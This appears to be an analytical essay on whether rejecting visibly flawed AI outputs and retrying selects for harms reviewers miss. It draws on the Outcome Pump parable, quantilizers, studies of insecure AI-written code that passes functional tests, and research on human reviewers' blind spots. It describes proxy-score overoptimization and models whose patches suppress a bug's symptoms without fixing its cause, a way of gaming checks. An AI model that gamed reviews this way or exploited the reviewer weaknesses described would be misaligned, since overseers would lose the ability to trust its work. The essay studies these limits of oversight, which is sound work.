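# Does rejecting visible failures and trying again select for harms the reviewer cannot see?

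## The reject-and-retry loop and the worry about it

A reject-and-retry loop is a way to get acceptable work from a system that often produces unacceptable work. A reviewer rejects any attempt that looks wrong and asks for another until one passes. People often use AI this way. Suppose a software engineer asks a coding model for a web page where customers can download their invoices. The first version crashes, and the second loads but adds up the totals wrongly. The third loads with the right totals and passes her tests, so she puts it on the company's site. She never checked whether the page verifies who is requesting an invoice, and it doesn't. Each invoice has a number in its web address, so any customer can read someone else's invoice by changing a digit.

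A crash on the engineer's own screen harms nobody, so the version she kept was more dangerous than the first one she threw away. But her rejections may have had nothing to do with that. Perhaps all three versions lacked the check, and she would have shipped the same flaw if the first had run. Or perhaps a system that is corrected only for visible failures will, over time, get better only at avoiding visible failures. People who worry about the loop usually mean something like the second explanation, but the evidence they offer often fits the first just as well.

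### The parts of the loop

Every such loop has a generator, which produces the attempts, and a reviewer, which may be a person, a set of automatic tests or another AI model. If the reviewer rejects an attempt, the generator tries again. This continues until the reviewer accepts an attempt or, in some loops, until the generator reaches a fixed number of retries.

A visible failure is a fault that the reviewer would notice with the time and tools available. A hidden harm is a harm that the reviewer would not notice during the review. Both definitions depend on who the reviewer is. A security specialist with a free hour would probably have tried changing the digit, so for him the missing check would have been a visible failure. Reviewers miss some harms by chance, as the engineer did when she missed the line even though she knows about access checks. Other harms are hidden because of the kind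 of harm they are. For example, a reviewer could not find a fault that appears only when ten thousand customers log in at once by looking at the page.

The base rate of something is how often it occurs among attempts before any filtering. The acceptance rate is the share of attempts the reviewer accepts. A false acceptance (many papers call it a "false positive") occurs when the reviewer accepts flawed or harmful work, such as the invoice page.

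No person can read millions of attempts, so AI developers often automate the reviewer. They show people pairs of outputs, ask which they prefer, and train a reward model to predict the answers. The reward model can then estimate how much people would approve of any new output. This estimate is called a proxy score because the developer optimises it in place of true quality, which nobody can measure directly.

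Developers use such scores in two main ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, changes the generator itself. People or a reward model rate its outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Best-of-n draws n attempts from an unchanged generator, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, so with n set to 16 it discards fifteen attempts, some of which might have been acceptable. Either method can lead to overoptimization, where raising the proxy score further stops improving true quality or starts to reduce it. A common way to limit this is to penalize KL divergence, a measure of how far the changed distribution of outputs is from the original one.

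### Four ways to try again

Different things can happen between a rejection and the next attempt. The engineer might run her request again in a fresh session. The model is unchanged and has no memory of the code she rejected, so the new attempt is another draw from the same distribution. This is resampling, and her verdict determines only whether she samples again.

More often she pastes in the error message and asks for a fix. The next attempt is then a revision of the rejected code, guided by her complaint. People revised work this way long before AI. *Value is Complex and Fragile*, a 2012 essay on the difficulty of telling a machine what we want, begins with a man in Oxford who asks a remote assistant to find him a bike he can buy that day. The assistant sends listings from all over the world. When he says the bike has to be local, she sends expensive ones in Oxford. When he asks for an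 inexpensive one, she sends children's bikes, and when he says it must fit an adult man, she sends bikes that need repair. Each new list fixes the fault he named but has another he hadn't thought to mention. He could see every one of these faults, so they were only mildly annoying.

The company behind the model may also collect the engineer's verdicts, along with those of many other users, and train on them. This changes the model itself, so it affects people who never rejected anything. The process is also a loop, though a slow one, and RLHF is its best-known form.

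In the largest version of the loop, the reviewer judges a whole model. A developer trains a model, finds dangerous behaviour in testing, discards the model and trains another, perhaps after changing the training process. Each attempt can take months, and the generator is the training process together with the people who decide how to change it.

Real projects combine resampling, revision and training. For example, a model already trained with RLHF writes several drafts, a program discards those that fail the tests, and an engineer sends the remaining draft back for changes. A claim about "the loop" that holds for one of these processes may fail for another, mostly because they differ in how much passes from the reviewer back to the generator. Resampling passes back almost nothing, revision passes back a written complaint, and training makes a lasting change to the model.

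### The Outcome Pump

The purest illustration of resampling is a thought experiment that involves no AI. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined the Outcome Pump, a device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If you set it to accept only heads and flip a coin, you will see heads. The device has no mind and violates no laws of physics. If the specified outcome is too unlikely, the device fails mechanically before that outcome occurs.

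The user can also assign each outcome its own reset probability. If the device resets 99% of the futures in which a coin lands heads and 1% of those in which it lands tails, the odds shift from 1:1 to 99:1 in favour of tails. In general, an outcome with prior probability p and reset probability r has a final probability proportional to p × (1 − r). Graded settings turn the device into something close to a maximiser. With a machine that produces money, Yudkowsky's user might assign a reset probability of 99.999999% to $10 and 99.99999% to $100, so that a future with $100 is ten times as likely to avoid a reset as one with $10, and continue the pattern for larger sums. This works even if nobody knows the largest sum the machine can produce.

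The user, who is in a wheelchair, sees a burning building with his elderly mother inside. The pump can't take instructions in English, but it has 3D scanners and can match patterns. He holds up a photograph of her head and shoulders, has the pump identify the rest of her body, and sets the reset probability to fall as she gets farther from the centre of the building. He presses Enter. The gas main explodes and blows the building apart, throwing her body high into the air and rapidly away from the centre.

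The pump has an Emergency Regret Button for such cases. If the user presses it, the pump resets with a probability of nearly 1, so it should almost never produce an outcome that upsets him enough to reach for the button. He can't remember ever having pressed it. As he starts to reach for it now, a burning beam falls out of the sky and kills him.

The beam falls for the same reason that the coin lands heads. The pump resets futures in which the user presses the button, so those that remain are the ones in which he does not want to press it or cannot. Because he cannot press it if he is dead, the fact that he has never pressed it is poor evidence that the pump has served him well. Within the story, the button still does some good. It removes nearly all the explosions that the user survives and objects to, so explosions should become rarer overall, although almost all of those that remain will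 be ones he does not survive.

Yudkowsky's user then rules out explosions by adding a condition that resets any future in which the building's materials end up spread over too large a volume. His mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck, which still meets his request because she is outside the building.

Yudkowsky drew a moral about values: "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." In a preface he added in May 2024, he complained that people were misreading the post as a claim that a superintelligent machine would fail to understand what humans want. He wrote that its subject is how much information it takes to specify human values at all. The post can be right about that without settling whether rejection selects for hidden harm. The story contributes the mechanism, a filter that responds to a signal and to nothing else.

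*Value is Complex and Fragile* retells the story but gives control of the Regret Button back to the user. The button rewinds time, and he presses it whenever he dislikes what he sees. After the explosion, the fall from the window and a dozen more presses, he carefully wishes for his mother to be sitting in the chair next to him within ten minutes, with no physical or mental damage. All thirteen firemen rush the house at once. One brings her out, and the other twelve die or suffer crippling injuries. The user sees this harm because he looks up. If he had been watching only the chair, it would have been hidden from him.

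### The "Accept Outcome" button

If a missing complaint proves little, one could require explicit approval instead. A newcomer to the web forum LessWrong, writing as quinesie in 2010 or 2011, proposed a version 2.0 of the pump that would reset the universe whenever a set period passed without anyone pressing an "Accept Outcome" button. The corresponding AI would simulate the world, report a projected outcome to a human, and carry out the plan only if the human accepted. Otherwise it would go back to calculating until it had another plan. Automatic rules could discard obviously unsuitable plans beforehand. In the worst case, quinesie thought, the machine would "submit utterly inane proposals until given more specific instructions or turned off."

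The reply was that this creates a universe in which the button gets pressed, but the outcome there need not be good. Something might fall on the button, or a cosmic ray might flip a bit in the computer that records the press. Others added that a building might collapse and drop a brick on the button, or that an AI might make everyone delirious, stupid and eager to press it.

Quinesie answered that these accidents arise only in the thought experiment. In the real design, Quinesie argued, a press means that the machine has convinced people to accept its proposal. Since the machine has no motives beyond modelling the world accurately, the chance that a stray bit would lead it to persuade them of something bad is as negligible as the chance that a cosmic ray caused an ordinary software bug. The critic maintained the general point that accepting an outcome does not imply that we would like it.

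Some of this is an engineering problem. Commenters under Yudkowsky's post suggested replacing the button with a long password, which a brick could not type and the user would enter only when satisfied. They suggested perhaps adding a random failsafe that limits how improbable an event the device can cause. One of them conceded that a strange sort of stroke or a man with a gun might still make the user enter the password. But a more secure signal does not help when a user enters the password freely, in good health and satisfied, because he has not noticed the firemen. The engineer with the invoice page was in that position.

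In another exchange under the same post, closer to present-day practice, a commenter argued that you could have the genie describe its plan, correct it if the plan involved exploding the building, and tell it to try again. He said a merely clueless genie would have no reason to hide anything, and only a malicious one would give a description that was inadequate in exactly the right way to fool you. The reply was that people have virtually no intuition for judging miracles, and that the bad consequences would be "non-obvious and possibly delayed." The commenter accepted that this could happen but denied that it mattered much, because ordinary human actions also have unforeseeable consequences and we put up with the risk. He assumed, without giving an argument, that the loop leaves the rate of such consequences roughly unchanged.

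### What was likely beforehand

The fullest objection to the parable is about base rates. Resetting time only draws again from futures that were already possible, and firefighters rescue people from burning buildings far more often than gas explosions throw them out. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post pointed out that each added condition (uninjured, sane, moving slowly) makes ordinary rescues a larger share of the remaining futures, and wondered how likely a nuclear bomb was compared with firefighters arriving.

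Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the pump the chance of a rescue within twenty minutes is one in ten, and the chance of an explosion that throws the mother clear is one in a million. A rule that accepts both equally leaves rescues ahead by 100,000 to 1. A rule that resets 99% of rescues and no explosions cuts those odds a hundredfold, but rescues still lead by 1,000 to 1. The explosion becomes the likely outcome only if the rule favours it enormously or excludes nearly everything ordinary. Other commenters gave an example of the latter, a wish that she be 100 metres away in five seconds. No fireman can carry anyone at the 72 kilometres an hour this requires. With a limit of twenty minutes, the wish is probably safe unless a rescue was very unlikely to begin with.

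Defenders of the parable replied that nobody knows what distribution of outcomes the pump samples from. If it works by nudging matter at the smallest scale, it might more easily produce a tiny rise in temperature that starts a chain reaction than a fire engine that set out five minutes earlier. Their opponents thought a nudge to a fireman's brain, or to the pump's own sensors, would be easier still. One of them added that if the device samples from some bizarre, inhuman distribution, the problem is the device rather than the wish. I think the disagreement should end there, on the question of what the generator produces.

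Another commenter under Yudkowsky's post observed that selecting for one trait often selects for a second, but only while the range of options is narrow. Tastiness was once a fair guide to healthy food, but it no longer is, because manufacturers can now search a far larger range of recipes for taste. A reviewer's sense of what looks right may likewise be a good guide only for the kinds of attempts the reviewer is used to seeing.

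### Three claims

The worry that retrying selects for hidden harm bundles together three claims, and someone can accept one of them while denying the others.

The mildest version of the worry is that most of the harms that survive review are hidden from the reviewer. One could test this on invoice pages by collecting the pages that engineers had accepted, having specialists find every fault, and counting how many of those faults the engineers could have spotted.

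A stronger claim is that accepted outputs carry hidden harm more often than unfiltered ones do. Counting faults in accepted pages cannot establish this, however many turn up, because the claim compares two rates. The same specialists would also have to check pages taken from the model before any were rejected.

The most serious claim is that the system itself produces more hidden harm after the rejections. One could test for this change without a reviewer by asking the model from before the rejections and the model from after them for the same invoice page a thousand times each, then counting how often each leaves out the access check.

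## How filtering changes the rate of hidden harm

In the simplest version of the loop, we can calculate whether accepted outputs contain hidden harm more often than unfiltered ones. Suppose the engineer resamples the invoice page until one version passes, with each attempt an independent draw.

Some attempts carry a hidden harm, and some of those pass her review. As a share of all attempts, the ones that do both come to P(harm) × P(accepted given harm). The first term is the base rate, and the second is the chance that she accepts an attempt that carries a hidden harm. Dividing by the acceptance rate gives the rate of hidden harm among the attempts she accepts:

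P(harm given accepted) = P(harm) × P(accepted given harm) / P(accepted)

This is Bayes' rule for a single attempt, but it holds for the whole loop too. The loop ends with a harmful page on the k-th try if she rejects k − 1 pages and then accepts a harmful one. That has probability (1 − P(accepted))^(k−1) × P(harm) × P(accepted given harm), and adding up these probabilities for every k gives the same formula again. So a page that passes on the third try is no more likely to be harmful than one that passes on the first. (This stops being true when tasks vary in difficulty, because a run of rejections then suggests a hard task.)

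Suppose that 2% of attempts carry a hidden harm and that the reviewer accepts half of all attempts. Out of 10,000 attempts, 200 are harmful and 5,000 pass. If harmful attempts pass as often as the others, 100 of them get through, and the rate among accepted attempts is still 2%. If only 20% of harmful attempts pass, 40 get through and the rate falls to 0.8%. If 90% pass, 180 get through and the rate rises to 3.6%. An observer couldn't tell these cases apart by the reviewer's rejection rate, which is 50% in all three.

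### What the reviewer reacts to

The reviewer judges an attempt by what she can see, such as whether the page loads, the totals are right and the code is tidy. A hidden harm therefore cannot be her reason for rejecting it.

We can sort the attempts into groups whose members look identical to the reviewer. Within a group she may accept some attempts and reject others, but her choice doesn't depend on the hidden harm, so the attempts she accepts have, on average, the same rate of harm as the whole group. Her review changes only how much each group contributes to the accepted attempts. If the rate is 2% in every group, it stays at 2% whatever her standards. If it is 1% among tidy attempts and 3% among untidy ones, favouring tidy attempts moves the accepted rate towards 1%. The burning beam in Yudkowsky's story is an extreme case of the opposite effect, where harmful outcomes are more likely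 to be accepted, because the harm itself kept the user from rejecting the outcome.

Warnings from automatic code scanners have little association with whether a program is insecure. These tools search a program's text for patterns that often signal a security flaw. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, examined AI-written programs that passed their functional tests, which check that a program does its job. Scanners found a relevant flaw in 15% of the insecure programs but also raised a false alarm on 12% of the secure ones. If 40% of working programs were insecure and a team rejected everything the scanner flagged, 39.2% of the remaining programs would still be insecure. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that scanners flagged only about 5% of the insecure working programs, and that for most models the flagged programs were hardly more likely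 to be insecure than the others. Scanners typically overlook missing checks, like the one on the invoice page, because missing code contains no pattern to match.

### The most that filtering can do

No attempt can pass with a probability above 1. Putting 1 in place of P(accepted given harm) gives a ceiling:

P(harm given accepted) ≤ P(harm) / P(accepted)

In the example, the worst case is that all 200 harmful attempts are among the 5,000 that pass, a rate of 4%. The proof doesn't depend on why harmful attempts look good, so even a generator that disguised its harms perfectly could not push the rate above 4% as long as its base rate stayed at 2%.

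The multiplier 1 / P(accepted) is also the average number of attempts needed for one acceptance. If a reviewer needs ten attempts on average, filtering can multiply the rate of hidden harm by at most ten.

The maximum possible rate of harm among accepted attempts therefore rises as the reviewer gets stricter. If she accepts only 2% of the 10,000 attempts, the 200 she keeps could be exactly the 200 harmful ones. They could also all be harmless, since there are 9,800 harmless attempts to choose from. If she rejects only 100 attempts, the rate ends up between 1.0% and 2.0%, whatever her reasons. Strictness gives her standards more influence over the rate, so it lowers the rate if they disfavour harmful attempts and raises it if they favour them. If her standards are unrelated to the harm, being strict only means she needs more attempts.

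Best-of-n has a similar upper limit on the rate of harm. The attempt it keeps can be harmful only if at least one of the n attempts was, so the rate is at most 1 − (1 − P(harm))^n, which is never more than n × P(harm). If the base rate is 2% and n is 16, these bounds are 27.6% and 32%. How close the actual rate comes to the limit depends on the score used to rank the attempts. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that the method performs optimally under mild conditions if n is well chosen, but that a large n can favour outputs that merely score well.

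### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a safety proposal on this ceiling in a 2016 workshop paper. She was worried about agents that maximise a score that leaves out something their operators care about. For example, an agent told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash in the process because its score doesn't account for crashes.

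Her alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a human might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the top 10%, or some other share q. This is equivalent to a reject-and-retry loop that draws actions from the base distribution, rejects any that score below the cutoff, and stops at the first that clears it, with an acceptance rate of q.

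A q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the same limit applies to the expected harm from whatever the designers left out of the score. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, the expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution for a 0.1-quantilizer and at most 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher expected score. A maximiser has no such limit because it always takes the top-scoring action, even one that a human would take once in a billion tries.

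The arithmetic that lets rejection double the rate of hidden harm also limits the increase, but whether that limit is reassuring depends on the base rate. If people acting normally cause a disaster one time in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer that imitates them causes one at most once in 100,000 times. But if 2% of the base actions are harmful, the limit allows every action of a 0.02-quantilizer to be harmful.

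*When to use quantilization*, a post on LessWrong, states the assumption that makes the method attractive. People who write down a score may forget some failures, but they should not forget the mistakes they often make themselves, so any harm missing from the score would be rare in the base distribution. This is plausible when the base distribution is careful human behaviour, but much less so when it comes from an AI model that often makes mistakes its user has never thought of.

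The guarantee also covers only one choice at a time. If a harm requires ten successive steps and each can become ten times as likely, the whole sequence can become ten billion times as likely. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

### Why the surviving harms are mostly hidden

The mildest version of the worry is that most harms that survive review are hidden. This can be true even if hidden harm has no link to how an attempt looks. In the earlier example, 200 of the 10,000 attempts carry a hidden harm. If another 800 carry a harm the reviewer would notice, such as a page that prints the database password on the screen, and no attempt has both, then hidden harms are 20% of all harms before review.

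She accepts 5,000 attempts, including 100 with hidden harms, so the rate of hidden harm is still 2%. She rejects nearly all the visible harms but knowingly lets 20 through because a deadline is close. Hidden harms now make up 100 of the 120 remaining harms, or 83%, while the total rate of harm has fallen from 10% to 2.4%.

Hidden harms can become a larger share of the harms that pass review even when review makes them rarer. If only 40 of the 200 had passed, the rate of hidden harm would have dropped to 0.8%, but hidden harms would still have made up two thirds of the harms that passed. A company that investigated its incidents would find that its reviewers had missed most of the causes, whether review had made hidden harm rarer, left it unchanged or made it more common.

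### When harmful attempts look worse, and when they look better

Rejecting visible failures may also remove hidden ones, most naturally because carelessness can cause both. A model that misunderstands a request or loses track of a large codebase may get the totals wrong and forget the access check in the same attempt. The wrong totals are then a sign that the check may be missing too.

*How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) reports several findings consistent with this. It examines code changes that AI systems wrote to resolve reported software problems. Vulnerabilities were more common when the change touched more files and when the report lacked details such as the steps to reproduce the problem. The OpenHands agent introduced 44 confirmed vulnerabilities, 35 of them on three problems. For one of these, it produced a change more than 500,000 lines long,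 which any reviewer would reject on sight.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, found a similar pattern with SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 requests for new features in real software projects. When the reference solution changed a single file, an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code in 67% of cases, and 23% of those working solutions were secure. When the reference solution changed more than two files, only 30% of the agent's solutions worked, and about 10% of those were secure. Hard tasks apparently cause both functional and security faults. But this pattern compares different tasks, and an engineer who retries one task needs to know whether the better-looking attempts at that task are safer.

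Another result from the same study suggests a weaker link. Zhao and colleagues had the agent list the likely security risks before it wrote any code. Its lists included 57% of the relevant risks for solutions that failed the functional tests, 56% for solutions that worked but were insecure, and 67% for solutions that worked and were secure. Functional failure was therefore a poor sign that the agent had overlooked the risks.

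Harmful attempts can also look better than the rest, either because the generator hides the harm on purpose or because it takes a shortcut that happens to hide it. Le (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, tested AI systems on 112 old bugs from 84 open-source projects. Newer models had become better at suppressing the symptoms of a bug, but had improved only slightly on tests written by the projects' developers. A patch that stops a crash without fixing its cause will be accepted by a reviewer who checks only for the crash.

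In one SusVibes task, the agent had to write a password check for the web framework Django. The secure version runs a dummy check when an account has no usable password, so that every response takes about the same time. The agent's version skipped this step and returned immediately. It passed the functional tests, but an attacker could use the difference in timing to work out which usernames exist. A reviewer who likes short, fast code would probably have preferred it to the secure version.

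Extra features can be risky too. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) compared successive models on a task that involves searching text. Earlier models' solutions used a plain search. Those from the newest Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek flagship models let the user supply a search pattern with wildcards and other operators, so an attacker can supply a pattern that ties up the computer.

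The association can also arise when a safety measure breaks something the reviewer checks. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a task in which a program stores a value in a web header. With an ordinary prompt, all five samples from one model worked but let an attacker insert extra header lines. When the model was given descriptions of relevant security weaknesses, four of five samples blocked the attack but also rejected legitimate values, so they failed the functional test. If someone pooled the ten programs and kept only those that worked, at least five in six of the remaining programs would be insecure, compared with five or six in ten before filtering.

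### Testing it on AI-written code

Security researchers have produced a lot of relevant data. If functional tests are the reviewer, a program that fails them is a visible failure, and a security flaw in a program that passes them is a hidden harm.

Working code is often insecure. Zhao and colleagues found that 57.0% of Claude 4 Sonnet's solutions worked but only 11.8% were both working and secure, so 79.3% of the working solutions were insecure. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded against about half of the correct programs in BaxBench, a benchmark of complete web backends. Newer models do better, though results vary with the tasks. In tests by Rahman and colleagues, 24–60% of working programs from openly available models were insecure, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

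These figures are rates after filtering. *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation* (2026) argues for measuring security this way, as a share of the programs that work, and anyone deciding whether to trust working code needs that number. Determining the filter's effect also requires the rate among failing programs, which many studies do not measure. Zhao and colleagues deliberately excluded failing solutions because a solution that implements nothing is trivially secure.

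Their numbers still limit how much filtering could have changed the share of insecure solutions. Solutions that worked but were insecure made up 45.2% of the total. If none of the failing solutions was insecure, 45.2% was also the insecure share before filtering, and the functional tests raised it by three quarters. If all the failing solutions were insecure, the share before filtering was 88.2%, and the tests lowered it by a tenth. So even on the most favourable assumption, passing the functional tests was only slight evidence that a solution was secure.

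*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) allows a fuller comparison because each of its 119 short programming tasks has one set of tests for function and another for security. Al Mamun and Uddin ran five models on these tasks and reported how many programs passed each set and how many passed both. These counts are enough to calculate the rate of insecurity before and after filtering. The table gives the share of programs that failed the security tests when the prompt did not mention security.

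| Model | All programs | Programs that worked | Programs that did not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 48% | 30% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45% | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 48% | 31% | 90% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 42% | 29% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19% | 4% | 100% |

For every model, working programs were far more likely than failing ones to pass the security tests. Taken at face value, this strongly supports the carelessness account. Keeping only working programs cut the share of insecure programs by about a third for the first four models and by more than three quarters for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

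The last column is a problem because CWEval counts a program that fails to build as insecure, even though it cannot run and so cannot leak anything. Its security tests also check some of a program's outputs, so a program can fail them because it is broken rather than insecure.

The result depends heavily on how one counts programs that failed their functional tests. If all of them were harmless, Gemma 4's rate before filtering would be 21% instead of 48%, and the functional tests would have raised it to 30%. The true rate before filtering is presumably between 21% and 48%, since an invoice page that crashes on loading leaks nothing, but one with wrong totals and no access check leaks every invoice.

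For the four open models, the filter would have had no effect if 65–71% of the recorded security failures among non-working programs were false alarms of this sort. A later experiment by Al Mamun and Uddin allows a rough estimate of the real share. Models repaired their own programs, and 58 programs went from failing the security tests to passing them. Of these, 30 had not built before the repair, so their earlier failures were false alarms. Another 18 became functional at the same time, so it is unclear whether the repair removed a real flaw. The share of false alarms was therefore probably between 52% and 83%, with the break-even range near the middle. These programs may not be typical, because they were written with security advice in the prompt and were ones that a repair could fix.

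Other studies can count code as secure when it does not work. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), an automated judge marked every security test as passed for two tasks in which the code had not run. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) found that techniques for making AI-written code more secure often worked by deleting the vulnerable part of the program or producing irrelevant output. On CWEval, working code is more often secure than failing code by the usual measures, but the data do not show whether working code is less often dangerous. Finding out would require attacking the failing programs that still run.

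Filtering changes the rate of hidden harm less as models improve, because there are fewer failures to reject. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the functional tests on 94% of its attempts at the CWEval tasks, while 28% of all its attempts worked but were insecure. At that pass rate, filtering can raise the insecure share by at most about 6% in relative terms. About 30% of the working programs were insecure, and the rate before filtering must have been between 28% and 34%, depending on how many of the failed attempts were also insecure.

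All these figures pool many tasks, while the engineer retries only one. Samples for a single task often differ little in security, which leaves a filter little to select. Rahman and colleagues found that the choice of task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, and the choice of model only 6%. For 86% of the insecure working programs, the other samples for the same task were all insecure too. Al Mamun and Uddin ran the coding agent Claude Code five times on each of 48 tasks, asking it to check that its code worked. On six of the tasks, all five runs produced insecure code. If the engineer's invoice page is a task of this kind, the three versions she saw probably all lacked the access check, and she could have rejected many more without getting a safe one.

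## What human reviewers miss

So far we have treated the chance that a harmful attempt passes review as a number we could choose. With a human reviewer, that chance depends on the reviewer's attention, knowledge and time. Experiments on radiologists, programmers and users of AI agents show roughly how large it can be, and some also show whether a second look would have caught what the first missed.

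### Misses by chance and misses by kind

Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of the faults in the code she reads. If her attention comes and goes, so that she has a 30% chance of missing each fault, a second reviewer with the same odds, working independently, would reduce the share missed to 9% (0.3 × 0.3), and a third would reduce it to 2.7%. But if she catches every fault she knows about, and the other 30% are faults that nobody with her training would recognise, more reviewers with the same training would still miss all of them.

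We can't tell from her miss rate alone which case we are in, and most real cases are mixtures. If 20% of faults are unrecognisable and she overlooks one in eight of the others, she again misses 30%. A second reviewer cuts this to about 21%, but adding more reviewers can't bring it below 20%.

Whether the reviewer can recognise a harm also matters when she works alone. In the earlier example with a 2% base rate, if she recognised and rejected 70% of the harmful attempts, at most 1.2% of the attempts she accepted would be harmful. Her review gives no such protection against harms she can't recognise.

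Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, ran an experiment that partly separates the two kinds of miss. They asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays, without mentioning security. For 80 of them, the code contained an SQL injection flaw, where a program pastes a user's input straight into a database command, so an attacker can add their own commands. For the other 66, the code failed to check the range of a number, so a user could profit by entering a negative one. Both flaws come from failing to check user input, but only the SQL injection follows a pattern that programmers know from textbooks.

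In the first review, 28 of the 80 missed the SQL injection and 52 of the 66 missed the unchecked number. (The rates in *Less is More* (2022) are similar: of 150 developers, 37% found one planted vulnerability and 53% found another.) Braz and colleagues then told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. This time 13 of the 28 found the injection, but only 7 of the 52 found the unchecked number.

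The 13 evidently knew enough to find the flaw the first time, and many said they had needed a reminder to think about security. The misses that remained after the warning (19% for the injection and 68% for the unchecked number) are closer to misses by kind, but not purely so, because some of these participants blamed inattention and others had mistaken an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability.

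A warning changes what the reviewer looks for, as well as prompting a second look. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar comparison. In routine readings of MRI scans, radiologists missed the lesions in 21 of 60 patients, while two radiologists who knew which type of lesion to look for missed them in four or five patients on average. So asking the original engineer whether the invoice page is secure may add more than having a colleague reread it to check again whether it works.

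### Rare faults

Reviewers miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search images for a target. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 old cases, half of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a breast-screening clinic. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer,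 and missed 12%.

Radiologists in the clinic seem to have missed these 15 cancers by chance. In the laboratory, each of the six radiologists found the same seven, and at least one found each of the other eight. But besides the number of cancers, the two settings differed in that the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them, while only one radiologist saw each case in the clinic.

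Even if rarity causes chance misses, a second reviewer may not cut the miss rate from 30% to 9%, because rarity affects both reviewers and their misses may not be independent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including having two people search together. The only remedy that raised detection was adding short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right, and this also produced more false alarms. Two separate reviews could still do better than two people searching side by side, who may influence each other.

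Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people want more evidence before reporting one, but found no reliable sign that people become worse at telling targets from other things. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. Under either explanation, the reviewer could have found the target.

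The laboratory figures may overstate the problem for people who review AI output. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger effect when participants were told after each image whether they were right, and few reviewers get such feedback. The engineer might not learn about the missing access check for months. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, a common sign of publication bias. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that in a fairly easy task, even novices did not miss more targets when targets were rare.

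### Unexpected faults

Reviewers can also miss a large, plainly visible fault because they are concentrating on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In a 2013 experiment, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in a series of chest scans. In the last scan they placed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, and according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 12 of them had looked directly at it.

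Radiologists also miss medically important findings in the same way they missed the gorilla. Hults and colleagues describe a later study in which 33 of 50 radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a large breast mass on the last scan. The review found only 14 papers on inattentional blindness in medicine, and many had too few participants or unclear criteria for what counted as noticing. In some, participants may have half expected something odd. The studies show that doctors overlook visible problems, but often can't show that inattentional blindness is the reason.

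An aid that improves performance on the main task can make people more likely to overlook other things. In one experiment, surgeons and trainees steered a camera to a target inside a model of a patient's head, with a loose screw and a misplaced optic nerve in view. Of the 17 who used an ordinary display, 12 noticed at least one of the two. Another 15 used an overlay that outlined the anatomy. The overlay made them more accurate at reaching the target, but only one of them noticed the screw or the nerve. In a different study, in which surgeons only watched a video, an overlay made no difference.

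Passing automated tests may similarly leave programmers so convinced that the code works that they don't check it for other problems. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which developers found unfamiliar AI-written code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct.

Expertise doesn't reliably help. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large one, probably because they had learned to ignore everything irrelevant to a match. Experienced police officers did better than trainees at spotting a gun on a dashboard during a simulated traffic stop, though a third of them still missed it. Police officers have reason to watch for guns, so experience may help mainly with dangers that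 a reviewer's work has taught her to expect.

### People checking AI

Reviewers of AI output may also trust it too much. The EU data protection supervisor's TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls it a mistake to assume that automation leaves human judgement unaffected. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

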